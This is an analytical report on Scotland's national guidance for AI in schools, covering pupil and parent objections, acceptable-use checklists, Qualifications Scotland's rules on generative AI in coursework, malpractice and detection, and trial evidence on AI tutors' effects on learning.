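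A school also couldn't fully guarantee that opting out won't disadvantage a pupil educationally. If the program improves pupils' maths, a girl who doesn't use it will probably learn less. The school can promise not to mark her down and to give her a decent alternative. It should also tell her what she might miss, so she can make an informed choice.

Under the present guidance, a pupil who objects to using AI often has the best chance of being excused if their teacher is sympathetic. Teachers decide whether and how to use AI, so they can usually excuse a pupil from a task without asking anyone. Two pupils with the same objection may therefore get different answers from different teachers. A school could avoid this by adopting the Edinburgh rule in its own approach to AI, which the national guidance does not prevent.

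### Parents who object

The Scottish Government directs parents' objections to the school's complaints or escalation process. It says AI policies should be in plain English and explain how parents can raise concerns. In its rights assessment, it counts giving parents this information as support for Article 5, which concerns parents' role in guiding their children. The guidance doesn't require schools to ask parents' permission.

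A complaints process is poorly suited to many of these objections. A mother who wants her eight-year-old to read a book with an adult instead of talking to an AI reading tutor may have no complaint about anyone's conduct. She would do better to ask his teacher first, and complain only if the school refused to discuss it.

The guidance also has no procedure for when a parent and child disagree. The boy may enjoy the reading tutor and dislike being the only one without it. For religious observance, the 2026 Act will require the school to tell the pupil about his parent's request, hear his views and try to discuss any objection with them both. If he still objects, the school must not withdraw him. A school could use the same procedure for AI, but it would not help a child who wanted to stop using the tutor against her parents' wishes. The 2026 Act doesn't give pupils their own right to withdraw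 from religious observance, though ministers can create one by regulations.

### Environmental concerns

The Scottish Government added a mention of the environment, but it includes nothing about how much energy or water AI uses. If a pupil asks whether using a chatbot for homework harms the climate, her teacher will have to look elsewhere for an answer.

The Scottish Government's advice to consider whether AI "is required at all" is more useful. A teacher could apply it when 28 geography pupils each want to generate several pictures of a volcano for a poster. Photographs from the library would do just as well and would probably teach the pupils more about real volcanoes. But neither of the guidance's checklists includes this question.

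In the government's summary of *Learning Beyond Boundaries*, pupils suggest that lessons use AI to tackle problems like climate change, while the young people in the workshops worried about AI's own environmental impact. A class could discuss both under the Edinburgh framework, since Kanwal describes sustainability as part of its component on children's rights and ethics.

In its rights assessment, the government treats the environment as if it had little to do with children's rights. It rates the effect on Article 24, the right to health, as neutral, although that article refers to the dangers of pollution and Hall thinks it could support an environmental case under the 2024 Act. One school's use of chatbots would be an unlikely subject for such a case, but the government had been told that the environment was a key concern for children, and it would have been reasonable to include a sentence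 explaining the neutral rating.

### No harm and no gaps?

The Scottish Government concludes that the guidance will have a positive effect on 12 articles of the convention and a neutral effect on the rest, with no potential for a negative effect on any. Article 36, on exploitation, is in both the positive and neutral lists, presumably by mistake.

The finding of no harm is plausible if the alternative is schools using AI with no national guidance. The guidance contains many cautions and few obvious dangers. But the government also says pupils should use AI and gives examples of how. If a school that had avoided AI starts using it after reading the guidance, its pupils face new risks, including the poor data practices in the audit. The benefits may be larger, but the assessment should have weighed them against those risks.

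Restricting AI can also affect children's rights. The guidance lets councils ban AI tools, and a blanket ban could take away a program that a disabled pupil relies on to write. The government discusses the benefits of such tools under Article 23, on disabled children, but does not consider what happens to a child whose council bans them.

The government justifies the positive ratings largely by quoting the guidance. Under non-discrimination, for example, it says the guidance "clearly states" that equity and fairness must underpin the use of AI. This shows good intentions, but the effect on children depends on what schools do. Because the guidance is non-statutory, the claim that it "will ensure" that schools use AI in children's best interests is too strong.

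The government found no gaps in the evidence that might prevent it from judging the impact, although it expected more evidence to emerge and promised updates. That finding is hard to accept. The youngest children in the research were seven, but Scottish children start school at four or five, so the assessment has no direct evidence from pupils in the first years of primary. The audit covered five products, and the assessment doesn't establish how many Scottish schools use them. The assessment also refers to "emerging evidence" of problems with chatbots without identifying any.

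The assessment also records no session in which children read and commented on the draft. Organisations that represent children did so, and the government used what children had said in earlier projects. Since the guidance tells schools to consult pupils, the government could fairly easily have shown a few classes a child-friendly draft and asked whether the answer on objections was good enough.

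Harris writes that such assessments are becoming part of how government works, but that Together's review of them found "still work to do". In this case, the most useful improvement would be to check what happens in schools. The government could ask a sample of schools how many pupils have objected to AI, what the schools did, and whether those pupils thought anyone had listened.

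## Acceptable use in class, homework and assessed work

Section 3 of the Scottish Government's guidance covers most of what a teacher needs to decide whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. It has a checklist of twelve questions, six for teaching and learning and six for administrative tasks, followed by examples of acceptable and unacceptable use. A teacher who answers "no" or "don't know" to any question in the relevant set should not use AI for that purpose. Work that counts towards a qualification comes under separate rules from Qualifications Scotland, which in some subjects forbid AI help that the guidance accepts in class.

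### The twelve questions

| | Teaching and learning | Administrative tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will the AI's output be an effective way for pupils to demonstrate their knowledge, skills or understanding? | Will the tool fully protect the privacy and security of pupils and staff, and comply with data protection law? |
| 2 | Can the teacher, or another responsible person in the school, provide supervision and guidance? | Do pupils and parents know that the school will use AI for this, and can children understand the information? |
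| 3 | Is the tool suitable for pupils of this age and stage? | Is the tool suitable and secure for the task? |
| 4 | Has the council approved the tool, and does it fit the council's and school's policies on AI? | Can staff check the output well enough to guarantee that it is accurate and fair? |
| 5 | Will the tool protect users' privacy and security, and comply with data protection law? | Will the tool help to minimise errors and bias? |
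| 6 | Does the tool uphold children's rights, and can pupils and parents get information about it? | Does everyone concerned know how the school will use and review the output, and can pupils and parents give their views? |

Treating "don't know" as "no" is a sensible default because it makes people learn about a tool before they use it. But a teacher can answer only the first two teaching questions from what she knows about the class. Her council is better placed to answer most of the rest, and could save teachers a lot of work by publishing its answers for each product it approves.

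The six teaching questions don't cover accuracy, which comes up twice in the administration questions, so a tutor that taught children a wrong rule about apostrophes could pass all six. Only the teaching questions cover council approval, although the safety guardrail requires teachers to stay within their council's permissions for everything.

#### An AI literacy tutor

Suppose a Primary 4 teacher has an AI reading tutor that gives children a short passage, asks questions about it, and offers a hint when they get stuck. She can supervise it if only one table uses it at a time. The council can tell her whether it has approved the tutor for eight-year-olds and what happens to the children's data, and the school can give families a page of plain information about it.

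If the first question is read literally, though, the answer is "no", because the children's own answers, not the tutor's output, show what they can do. That would rule out the government's own example. The teacher could instead take "output" to mean whatever the children produce while using the tutor, which is probably what officials meant.

The wording would suit coursework better, and may have come from guidance on it. In 2025 the SQA published a three-question test for assessed work, with an introduction almost identical to the government's. One of its questions is whether AI would undermine the need for pupils to give genuine evidence of their skills. That is a real risk when a pupil writes an essay for marks, but not when she practises with a tutor. A "yes" rules AI out on the SQA's test, while a "no" rules it out on the government's checklist, so anyone using both has to remember which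 one she is reading.

Lesson planning doesn't fit either set of questions very well. A history teacher might ask Gemini for three ways to start a lesson on the Jacobites. If this counts as teaching, she has to ask whether the tool is suitable for pupils. She would have to answer "no", because the version in Glow was for staff only when the guidance came out, even though the government lists drafting starter activities as an acceptable use. If it counts as administration, the school has to tell pupils and parents about it, though one notice at the start of the year would probably be enough. The administrative questions are otherwise the better fit.

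#### A pupil's progress report

The example for administrative tasks is a progress report. A maths teacher with 28 to write might type "good on fractions, rushes, last two homeworks missing" for one boy, and an AI tool could turn this into a paragraph for his parents.

A council-approved system with a proper contract should pass on privacy, but her personal chatbot account should not. She is well placed to check the output because she knows the boy and can compare it with her own notes. Nobody can guarantee accuracy, but she would notice if the tool had changed "rushes" to "struggles to concentrate", which his parents might take very differently.

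The fifth question is harder to answer. If she already writes accurate reports, AI probably won't reduce her errors. It will save her time, which is why she wants it, but none of the questions counts that as a benefit. On a strict reading, she should write all 28 reports herself. A more reasonable reading is that the reports, once she has checked them, should contain no more mistakes or bias than before. She can roughly test for bias by giving the tool identical notes about an invented girl and an invented boy and comparing the paragraphs.

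The sixth question, which is easy to overlook, concerns what parents need to know. They should be told that a teacher reads every report before it goes out, and whom to contact if they would prefer one without AI. They may not get one, because the government requires only a way for parents to express their views.

### What separates acceptable from unacceptable uses

The government lists nine acceptable uses of generative AI for pupils. They can use it to make practice questions, explain a difficult concept, comment on a draft, summarise a long text, practise a language or plan their revision. They can also ask it for story ideas, get it to rewrite a passage in another author's style, and generate images as a starting point for their own artwork. In each case the pupil still has work to do, such as answering the questions or revising the draft.

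The eight acceptable uses for teachers differ in this respect, because AI often does a whole piece of work. It can write a text at three levels of difficulty, a quick quiz, a lesson plan, or training materials for staff. It can also translate for pupils who are learning English, look for patterns in progress data, suggest activities for individual pupils and handle routine tasks such as attendance. A teacher loses very little by having AI write a quiz, provided she checks it, whereas a pupil who has AI write an answer misses the practice the quiz was meant to give. The list for pupils therefore depends mainly on whether AI helps with the work or does it for them, and the list for teachers on whether someone has reviewed the result.

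Disclosure also matters, but less consistently. The table compares the seven unacceptable uses with the nearest thing the government accepts.

| Unacceptable use | What is wrong with it | Nearest acceptable use |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil submits AI-generated work as their own | Substitution, and hidden | Getting ideas from AI, then writing the piece |
| A pupil uses AI in an exam or coursework that doesn't permit it | Breaks the conditions of the assessment | Revising with AI-made practice questions |
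| A pupil regularly uses AI for summaries or arguments without engaging with the material | Substitution | Summarising a long text and checking the summary |
| A teacher copies generic AI feedback without reviewing the pupils' work | Unreviewed | None listed |
| A teacher depends too much on AI for assessments or decisions | Substitution | Using AI analysis alongside her own observations |
| A teacher enters pupils' names, assessment data or safeguarding issues into a non-compliant tool | Breaks data protection law | Analysing progress data in an approved system |
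| A teacher doesn't disclose that she used AI in lesson planning or feedback | Hidden | Adapting an AI lesson plan, and being open about it |

The eight examples of acceptable use for teachers surprisingly omit feedback, which many teachers will want to know about more than attendance. The government objects to AI feedback that nobody has personalised or reviewed, which implies that feedback a teacher has reviewed is acceptable.

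Following the demand for disclosure literally would be tiresome for teachers, who would have to announce even that they had used AI for a five-minute warm-up, which pupils are unlikely to care about. Disclosure matters more for written feedback, because a pupil reasonably assumes that the person who signed the comment thought of it. Pupils have less to disclose in ordinary classwork. Apart from the entry on submitting AI work as their own, only the entry on images mentions crediting AI, and only "where appropriate".

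The guidance promises "real-world" case studies, but these examples are generic. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few points to consider, with no named school, age group or product. The advice on practice questions is therefore the same for an eight-year-old and a 17-year-old, and a teacher can't find out what happened when a real class tried it. Some local advice is more specific. The *S4-S6 Prompt Library*, a Scottish Borders resource for the last three years of secondary school, tells pupils to name their qualification level and the exam command word, such as "explain" or "evaluate". It also suggests that pupils tell the AI to ask them questions instead of writing a full model answer.

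### When a summary replaces the reading

Pupils will often come close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of summaries. For example, a history teacher might set a 20-page chapter every week.

A pupil who reads a chapter and then has AI cut her notes to a page for revision is clearly using it acceptably. It is probably also acceptable to read an AI summary first for an overview and then read the chapter. The Scottish Government wants pupils to engage with the full text "at an appropriate stage of their learning", which doesn't have to be before they read a summary.

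If a pupil has a cold one week and reads only the summary, she has gone against the advice to avoid "over-reliance that bypasses full reading". But the guidance treats this as unacceptable only when it is done regularly, so her teacher has no reason to treat one week as misconduct. If she has read none of the chapters by November, she is clearly doing it regularly. The guidance doesn't specify how many weeks, between one and ten, would make it a problem, and any number would have been arbitrary.

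How often a pupil uses summaries is probably the wrong test. A boy with dyslexia might get a summary every week, use it to find the three most important pages, and read those closely with a support assistant. He relies on AI more than the girl with a cold did, but unlike her, he is engaging with the material.

The advice to verify summaries is more useful than the word "regularly". Pupils who check a summary against the chapter have to read a good part of the chapter, so they can't rely too heavily on the summary. The teacher won't see them checking, but she can ask in class which of the historian's examples was the least convincing. Pupils who have read only a list of key points will struggle to answer.

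### Homework

The entry behind the STV News headline on homework covers any work, not just homework, that a pupil submits "without edits or acknowledgement". The wording is rather loose, because a pupil who copies an AI essay and changes six words has made edits. That pupil is still breaking the spirit of the guidance, since the government describes AI outputs elsewhere in the list as "learning aids, not final submissions". A teacher would do better to quote that line than the entry itself.

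The checklist is difficult to apply to homework. School staff cannot supervise pupils at home, so a teacher setting homework that uses an AI tutor would have to rely on guidance beforehand and perhaps a record of the session afterwards. It is doubtful whether that counts as "appropriate supervision".

Most pupils who use AI at home probably weren't told to by a teacher, and the checklist, which is for staff, doesn't cover what they choose to do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scottish Education*, Mroczkowski, Lawson and Green (2025) surveyed 2,687 learners (2,697 elsewhere in the report) for the SQA in April 2025, including 1,787 in schools. Two-thirds of the school pupils had used generative AI. Among those who named the tools they used, 72 per cent mentioned ChatGPT and 17 per cent Snapchat, a messaging app with a built-in chatbot. If a council refused to approve either for lessons,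 it would have little effect on homework.

Teachers can control the tasks they set. In its answers to teachers' questions, the Scottish Government suggests assignments with "outcomes unattainable through AI-generated responses", or tasks in which pupils analyse and criticise what AI has written. The first suggestion is becoming less practical, since few written tasks for a 14-year-old are now beyond a good chatbot. It works better if the task depends on information the chatbot doesn't have, such as why one group's pendulum results differed from those at the next table. The second works well in a lesson but less well as homework, because a pupil can use one chatbot to criticise another's output.

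### Work that counts towards a qualification

Qualifications Scotland's rules cover all its summative assessments, including tasks that schools devise to meet course requirements. Teaching methods are outside its remit.

Qualifications Scotland's *Generative AI in assessment* (2026) sets out the current rules. It was published in August and applies from the 2026–27 session "until further notice". Pupils may use generative AI if it doesn't undermine their ability to demonstrate the knowledge, understanding and skills that the qualification requires, but they should discuss it with their teacher first. They can't cite AI as a source of facts. Submitting its outputs or ideas as their own is malpractice and can lead to the cancellation of an award.

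Pupils must also acknowledge any use of AI, naming the tool and saying what it did. One of the sample acknowledgements begins "ChatGPT was used to generate ideas for…". Acknowledgement is an extra condition, so it does not make an otherwise unacceptable use acceptable. An essay that ChatGPT wrote is still no evidence of a pupil's ability, even if she acknowledges using it.

To help teachers judge particular cases, the SQA set three questions in June 2025, and the 2026–27 rules still refer teachers to them:

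1. Will AI substitute for pupils' acquisition of key skills, knowledge and understanding?
2. Will it undermine the need for pupils to give genuine evidence of these?
3. Do pupils get marks for the activity that AI would carry out?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the use is unacceptable, though this may not apply to a disabled pupil whose assessment arrangements were agreed in advance.

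In music, for example, a pupil who composes a song for National 5, Higher or Advanced Higher, the main school qualifications, may use AI to write the lyrics, because the marks are for the music and lyric writing isn't assessed. But she may not use AI to write the composing review, in which she explains her decisions and how she developed her ideas. The review earns marks, and an examiner would learn nothing about the pupil from one written by AI.

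The third question makes the answer depend on the marking scheme, so the same help can be allowed in one subject and forbidden in another. Pupils may use AI to check spelling and grammar in the Advanced Higher computing project, but not in the English writing portfolio, because the writing itself is being assessed. The SQA found no acceptable use of AI in National 5 and Higher computing assignments. These rules are logical, but a pupil taking both subjects could easily mix them up.

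#### Where classroom habits become malpractice

English is also the subject in which the national guidance and the assessment rules differ most. In class, pupils may ask AI for ideas for a story and for comments on the structure, tone or clarity of a draft. In the English portfolio, the SQA does not allow AI to supply key ideas, a specific plan, advice on rephrasing or corrections to punctuation. It does allow AI to suggest source material for research.

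A girl who spends two years doing the first, with her teacher's encouragement, may carry on when she starts her Higher portfolio. The government includes a reminder to follow the assessment rules in its entry on draft feedback but not in its entry on ideas for creative writing, although the SQA forbids both kinds of help. Pupils in the survey by Mroczkowski and colleagues described these habits. One used AI for ideas about what to write in an English essay, and another used it to find grammatical errors to avoid losing marks "in important assignments". Whether either broke a rule depends on which piece of work they meant.

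Disabled pupils can use assistive technology that needs generative AI to function, provided it doesn't compromise the assessment. If a pupil with dyslexia relies on an AI writing assistant, the school should decide before she starts the assessment whether she can use it, because pupils may not normally use AI to correct spelling in English.

Qualifications Scotland's assessment rules let pupils choose not to use AI, which gives them more freedom than the national guidance does. A 14-year-old who objects to chatbots on principle needs his teacher's agreement to avoid them in class, but two years later he can refuse to use one for his Higher coursework without giving a reason.

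### What changed for 2026–27

The August document made only one substantive change to the previous session's rules, which were set out in the SQA's *Generative AI in assessment*. Pupils could previously use AI either when it didn't undermine their ability to show what they could do or when the course specification explicitly allowed it. Now, even when the specification allows it, using AI must not undermine that ability. The version note doesn't mention this change and lists only the removal of references to the SQA and improvements to the language.

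This makes the second condition redundant, because the first is enough on its own and the second is never enough without it. In practice, the redundancy probably affects almost nobody, since a course is unlikely to allow AI for the skill it assesses unless that skill is using AI.

Other official summaries don't yet reflect the 2026–27 document. Qualifications Scotland's web page introducing it, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in assessments*, gives the two situations without the new proviso. The Scottish Government's March guidance joins them with "and", so a teacher could wrongly think that pupils always need explicit permission in the course specification. The music specification, for example, wouldn't have to mention AI lyrics for a pupil to use them.

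The bigger change came in June 2025, when the SQA adopted a position that, unlike its original one, identified potentially acceptable uses and referred to assistive technology, according to its equality impact assessment (SQA, 2025). Tes' *3 questions to tell teachers if AI use is appropriate* (2025) reports that teachers had asked for advice on individual subjects. The SQA (2025) stressed when announcing the new position that it was "not endorsing or mandating" generative AI.

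The examples may need to change sooner than the rules. Qualifications Scotland (2026) consulted until 2 October on changes to how several courses are assessed, including Advanced Higher English and music at all three levels. If a revised music course gave marks for lyrics, the SQA's best-known example would no longer be correct.

### What pupils hear about cheating

Pupils get a blunter message than their teachers. Qualifications Scotland's *Your coursework* (2026), a web page for pupils dated 30 September, answers the question "Can I use GenAI?" with "No." It then says that these tools can be helpful for researching coursework, and that pupils who choose to use them must still show their own knowledge. The full answer amounts to "sometimes", but a pupil who stops at the first word will think she can't use AI for her song lyrics.

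*Using AI with Learners*, from the same Scottish Borders site as the prompt library, says that AI must not generate coursework for submission. If Qualifications Scotland wants a short rule for pupils, this one is better. It would also wrongly exclude the lyrics, but pupils could still use AI for research and revision.

Many pupils already worry that using AI will be seen as cheating. When Mroczkowski and colleagues asked what made learners less likely to use AI, this was the most common answer, selected by 62 per cent of all respondents and 64 per cent of those in schools. Fake or biased content was selected by 49 per cent of those in schools. Tes' *Students reluctant to use AI for fear of cheating accusations* (2025) highlighted another of the results, that only 55 per cent of school pupils thought their school had been clear about when and how to use AI.

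"Avoid being seen as cheating" covers both a pupil who fears a false accusation and one who thinks using AI is cheating, and only the first has grounds for complaint. The SQA recruited respondents through its own panel, social media accounts and coordinators in schools and colleges, and teenagers answering an exam body's questions about cheating may present themselves as slightly more scrupulous than they are. The survey also took place before the June 2025 rules and almost a year before the national guidance, so it can't show whether either has helped.

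Still, the result suggests that fear of being accused may deter pupils from uses of AI that nobody would object to, such as asking it to explain photosynthesis, without stopping those who are happy to cheat. Clearer rules would mostly help the worried pupils. It would also help them if teachers talked about the rules, since only 31 per cent of respondents said they heard about AI from teachers or lecturers, compared with 79 per cent who said they heard about it on social media.

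### How many cases the exam body finds

The latest malpractice figures are for the 2024–25 session, before the current approach began. Qualifications Scotland's *National Qualifications 2025* (2026), published on 9 April, records 211 cases of malpractice by candidates, up from 173 the year before. Plagiarism accounted for 69, and 44 of those involved AI. In 2023–24, 51 of the 92 plagiarism cases involved AI.

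AI therefore features in most of the plagiarism that the exam body finds, but the numbers are small. Slightly more candidates (47) were caught taking a mobile phone into the exam room. The fall from 51 to 44 is small enough to be chance, and pupils may also have got better at hiding what they did. In the Inverness Courier, Martyn Ware, a director at the SQA, pointed out that coursework had returned in many subjects in 2024 after a break, which gave pupils more opportunity to misuse AI. That helps explain the earlier figure but not the fall, since coursework counted in both years.

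As penalties for malpractice of all kinds, 96 candidates lost all their marks for the component concerned and 18 lost the whole award. Qualifications Scotland doesn't publish separate penalty figures for AI cases.

The 44 cases don't show how many pupils submitted AI-written work, because they include only pupils whom someone suspected and the exam body then penalised. The figure could be low because cheating was rare, or because it was common but rarely caught.

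### Whether anyone can tell

In *Your NQ presentation 2025*, the SQA, Scotland's exam body, told pupils that spotting plagiarism and collusion "isn't difficult", because teachers know their pupils' work, markers know their subject, and the SQA has software. The claim is partly a deterrent, and it is more convincing for traditional copying than for AI.

The software is the weakest part of the claim. Qualifications Scotland tells pupils that it helps to identify plagiarism, collusion and the use of generative AI "by matching copied text with the sources it has been taken from". This works well for a paragraph copied from Wikipedia, but a chatbot usually composes new text for each request, so there may be no source to match. Software can instead look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, but this gives only a probability, and some people naturally write like AI. In its explanation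 to pupils, Qualifications Scotland doesn't mention whether its software does this or give an error rate.

Even a fairly good detector would lead to false accusations. Suppose 150 pupils submit English portfolios and five of them used AI. A detector that caught 80 per cent of AI work and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest work would pick out four of the five, plus one or two innocent pupils. Roughly a quarter of the accusations would be false. One pupil in the survey by Mroczkowski and colleagues complained that a detector "can detect you as using AI when you haven't".

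A teacher has seen the pupil's other work, which gives her an advantage over software. If a boy who writes short, plain sentences hands in a polished essay with words he never uses, she can ask him what they mean. But he may have worked hard on it, and a pupil who tells the chatbot to write like a 16-year-old will be harder to spot. Neither the malpractice figures nor the survey measures how accurately teachers identify AI-written work. Qualifications Scotland could test this by slipping some AI-written portfolios in among real ones and counting how many its markers reported.

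Watching pupils write is more dependable. The SQA in effect accepted this in its advice on the Data Citizenship National Unit, where AI could generate all the evidence pupils must produce. It recommended that they do the work under supervision and said the time allowed was unimportant. Pupils already draft their English portfolios under supervision. Qualifications Scotland's *International approaches to the assessment of writing in the age of AI* (2026) compared this with practice in seven other places, including Norway, New Zealand and Singapore. It found that many assess planning and drafting as well as the final text, or have pupils talk about what they wrote.

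Qualifications Scotland concluded that its approach to the portfolio "is working well at present", on the grounds that it matches emerging practice abroad. That is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that pupils have stopped using AI. Even with supervised drafting, a pupil can get a plan from a chatbot the night before and memorise it, although she would still have to write the essay herself in front of the teacher.

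England's exams regulator, Ofqual, sounds more worried. In March, its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) told school leaders that the chief regulator had written to exam boards with "serious concerns about AI-generated coursework". In April, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advised awarding bodies on what "all reasonable steps" against such malpractice might involve. By July, Ofqual was also looking at the design of qualifications, and Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reported that plans for written coursework in England's reformed qualifications would face "far more scrutiny". Scotland has so far kept extended writing in its English courses and relied on teachers to supervise it.

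## Evidence on learning and teachers' workload

The Scottish Government says AI can help teachers find gaps in pupils' learning and tailor lessons to them, and can cut workload by doing routine tasks quickly. It also says that pupils and teachers who depend on AI too much may suffer a "loss of critical skills".

The Scottish Government words these claims cautiously and admits that the evidence is still emerging. But in its introduction and its answers to teachers' questions, it names no study that supports any of them. The research it mentions there is about children's views of AI and the risks to their rights. An English trial on lesson planning and a Turkish trial on maths practice were both published before the guidance, so officials could have cited them.

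### Answers or hints

A trial that Bastani and colleagues ran in a Turkish high school and published in 2025 is the best evidence that relying on AI can harm pupils' learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, nearly 1,000 pupils practised maths in three groups. One group had a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, another had a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only ordinary resources such as the textbook.

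Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but did 17 per cent worse on the test that followed, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. That is roughly the difference between 60 marks and 50. Pupils who got hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group. The hints removed most of the harm to test results, but the gain in practice didn't produce a matching gain on the test.

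A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working very well. A Scottish teacher who sets homework with a chatbot also sees only practice scores, so she should test the class without the chatbot before deciding that it helps.

The result probably carries over to older secondary pupils in Scotland, because pupils outside Turkey are also tempted to copy answers. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that also makes them more tempting to copy from. The trial showed that pupils learned less of a new topic than they would have without the chatbot, but not that they lost skills in maths they already knew.

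### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

A tool that withholds answers can also fail because pupils ignore it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and appears beside the exercises on the Khan Academy website. Their trial covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. The pupils were roughly 11 to 14, were behind in maths, and already attended daily small-group support sessions. Randomly chosen year groups used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. The others continued their usual support, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

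The pupils assigned to Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On most tests, a gain of this size would move a pupil ranked in the middle of a group of 100 past two or three of the others.

Even that small gain may not be due to AI at all, because Oreopoulos and Low point out that it is about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or "idk". Pupils didn't use Khanmigo detectably more when Khan Academy made the chat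 window open automatically.

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen pupil who wanted a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

This is probably the most useful of the trials for a Scottish council. It was long and took place in ordinary state schools, and the sessions resembled the extra help many pupils get in the first years of secondary school. The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year. Human tutoring raises scores by around 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to the research Oreopoulos and Low review, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil. A council could reasonably pay for the practice software, but it shouldn't expect the AI tutor to make much difference.

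A related experiment in the same school district isolated the effect of AI better, because pupils used the same maths program with or without it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils and tested them a week later (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*). AI helped pupils correct their mistakes, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The most encouraging results on the later test came when the program also required pupils to master one skill before starting the next, and even those gains were only marginally significant.

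Pupils may use a tutor more when teachers set the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use on problems their teachers chose. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Those who practised more may have been keener on maths, so the figure doesn't show that Goblins helped. But most such tutors get less use than this. In a Stanford study mentioned by LA School Report, pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another.

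### Lessons led by a teacher

The largest gain for school pupils came from a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built AI into their lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reported on 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had their normal lessons. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic and wrote starting prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini, in a mode designed to ask questions before giving answers, and the class discussed what they had learned.

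Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. In a line of 100 pupils ranked by attainment, the pupil in the middle would overtake about ten others instead of two or three. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is not a useful guide for Scottish head teachers, because it is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where many pupils learn little in a year. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so a good AI tutor may add more there than in a Scottish class with a trained maths teacher.

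The trial tested Gemini together with pair work and discussion, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from each. Google was also evaluating its own product, although it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. If the benefit rose steadily with pupils' earlier maths ability, a pupil one standard deviation below the average gained only about 0.06, roughly what the Tennessee pupils gained in a year. A Scottish school that copied these lessons to help children who were behind might therefore widen the gap between them and their classmates.

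The trial closest to Scotland was in the UK, where Google and Eedi tested an AI tutor with human tutors checking every message it wrote. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with the supervised AI tutor. On the first question of the next topic, 66 per cent of pupils with the AI tutor answered correctly, compared with 61 per cent with a human tutor and 56 per cent with a written hint (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). The AI tutor's advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, but its advantage over written hints almost certainly is not.

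Few Scottish schools could provide that much supervision. Oreopoulos and Low also note that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human. A school that followed the Scottish advice on transparency couldn't do that, and some pupils might make less effort if they knew the tutor was a machine.

### Two university trials

Results from universities need more caution because university students are older and study more independently than school pupils. The most alarming result comes from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 30 instructors and the 2,379 students taking their courses. They randomly gave some of the instructors an AI study assistant for their courses. Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower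 with the assistant. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

It is hard to see how the assistant could have done this much damage. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used it. If the harm fell only on a similar share of students in the matched sections, each of them would have had to drop about two and a half standard deviations, from the middle of the class to almost the bottom. Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings. Giving a course an assistant may instead change how people teach or study even if they don't open it, but showing that would take better evidence than one term at one university.

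The university's provost, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, was also cautious. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). The university has delayed giving the assistant to everyone, and Scottish councils could learn from that decision, however they interpret the grades. The trial also provides little evidence about AI that gives hints, because only two instructors were still using the assistant's tutoring mode at the end of the term.

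A trial at 19 universities had the opposite result. Instructors designed their own ways of using AI in their courses, and their students did 0.32 standard deviations better, mostly on supervised exams with pen and paper (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026)). These instructors had thought about what the AI was for, whereas most instructors at Maryland left the assistant on its default setting. That may explain the different results, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

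### Teachers who prepare lessons with AI

Most of these trials tested tutors for pupils. The Scottish Government's claim about tailoring is mainly about teachers using AI to spot gaps and adapt their materials, which none of the trials tested directly. The closest is a Turkish experiment on teachers by Sungu and colleagues, and its results are discouraging.

Sungu's team followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools for ten weeks in 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. A randomly chosen group of teachers got an AI assistant that could draw on the national curriculum, which they mostly used to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons slightly less interesting, enjoyable and important than other pupils did. Average achievement didn't change, but it fell among pupils whose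 teachers had weaker results before the experiment.

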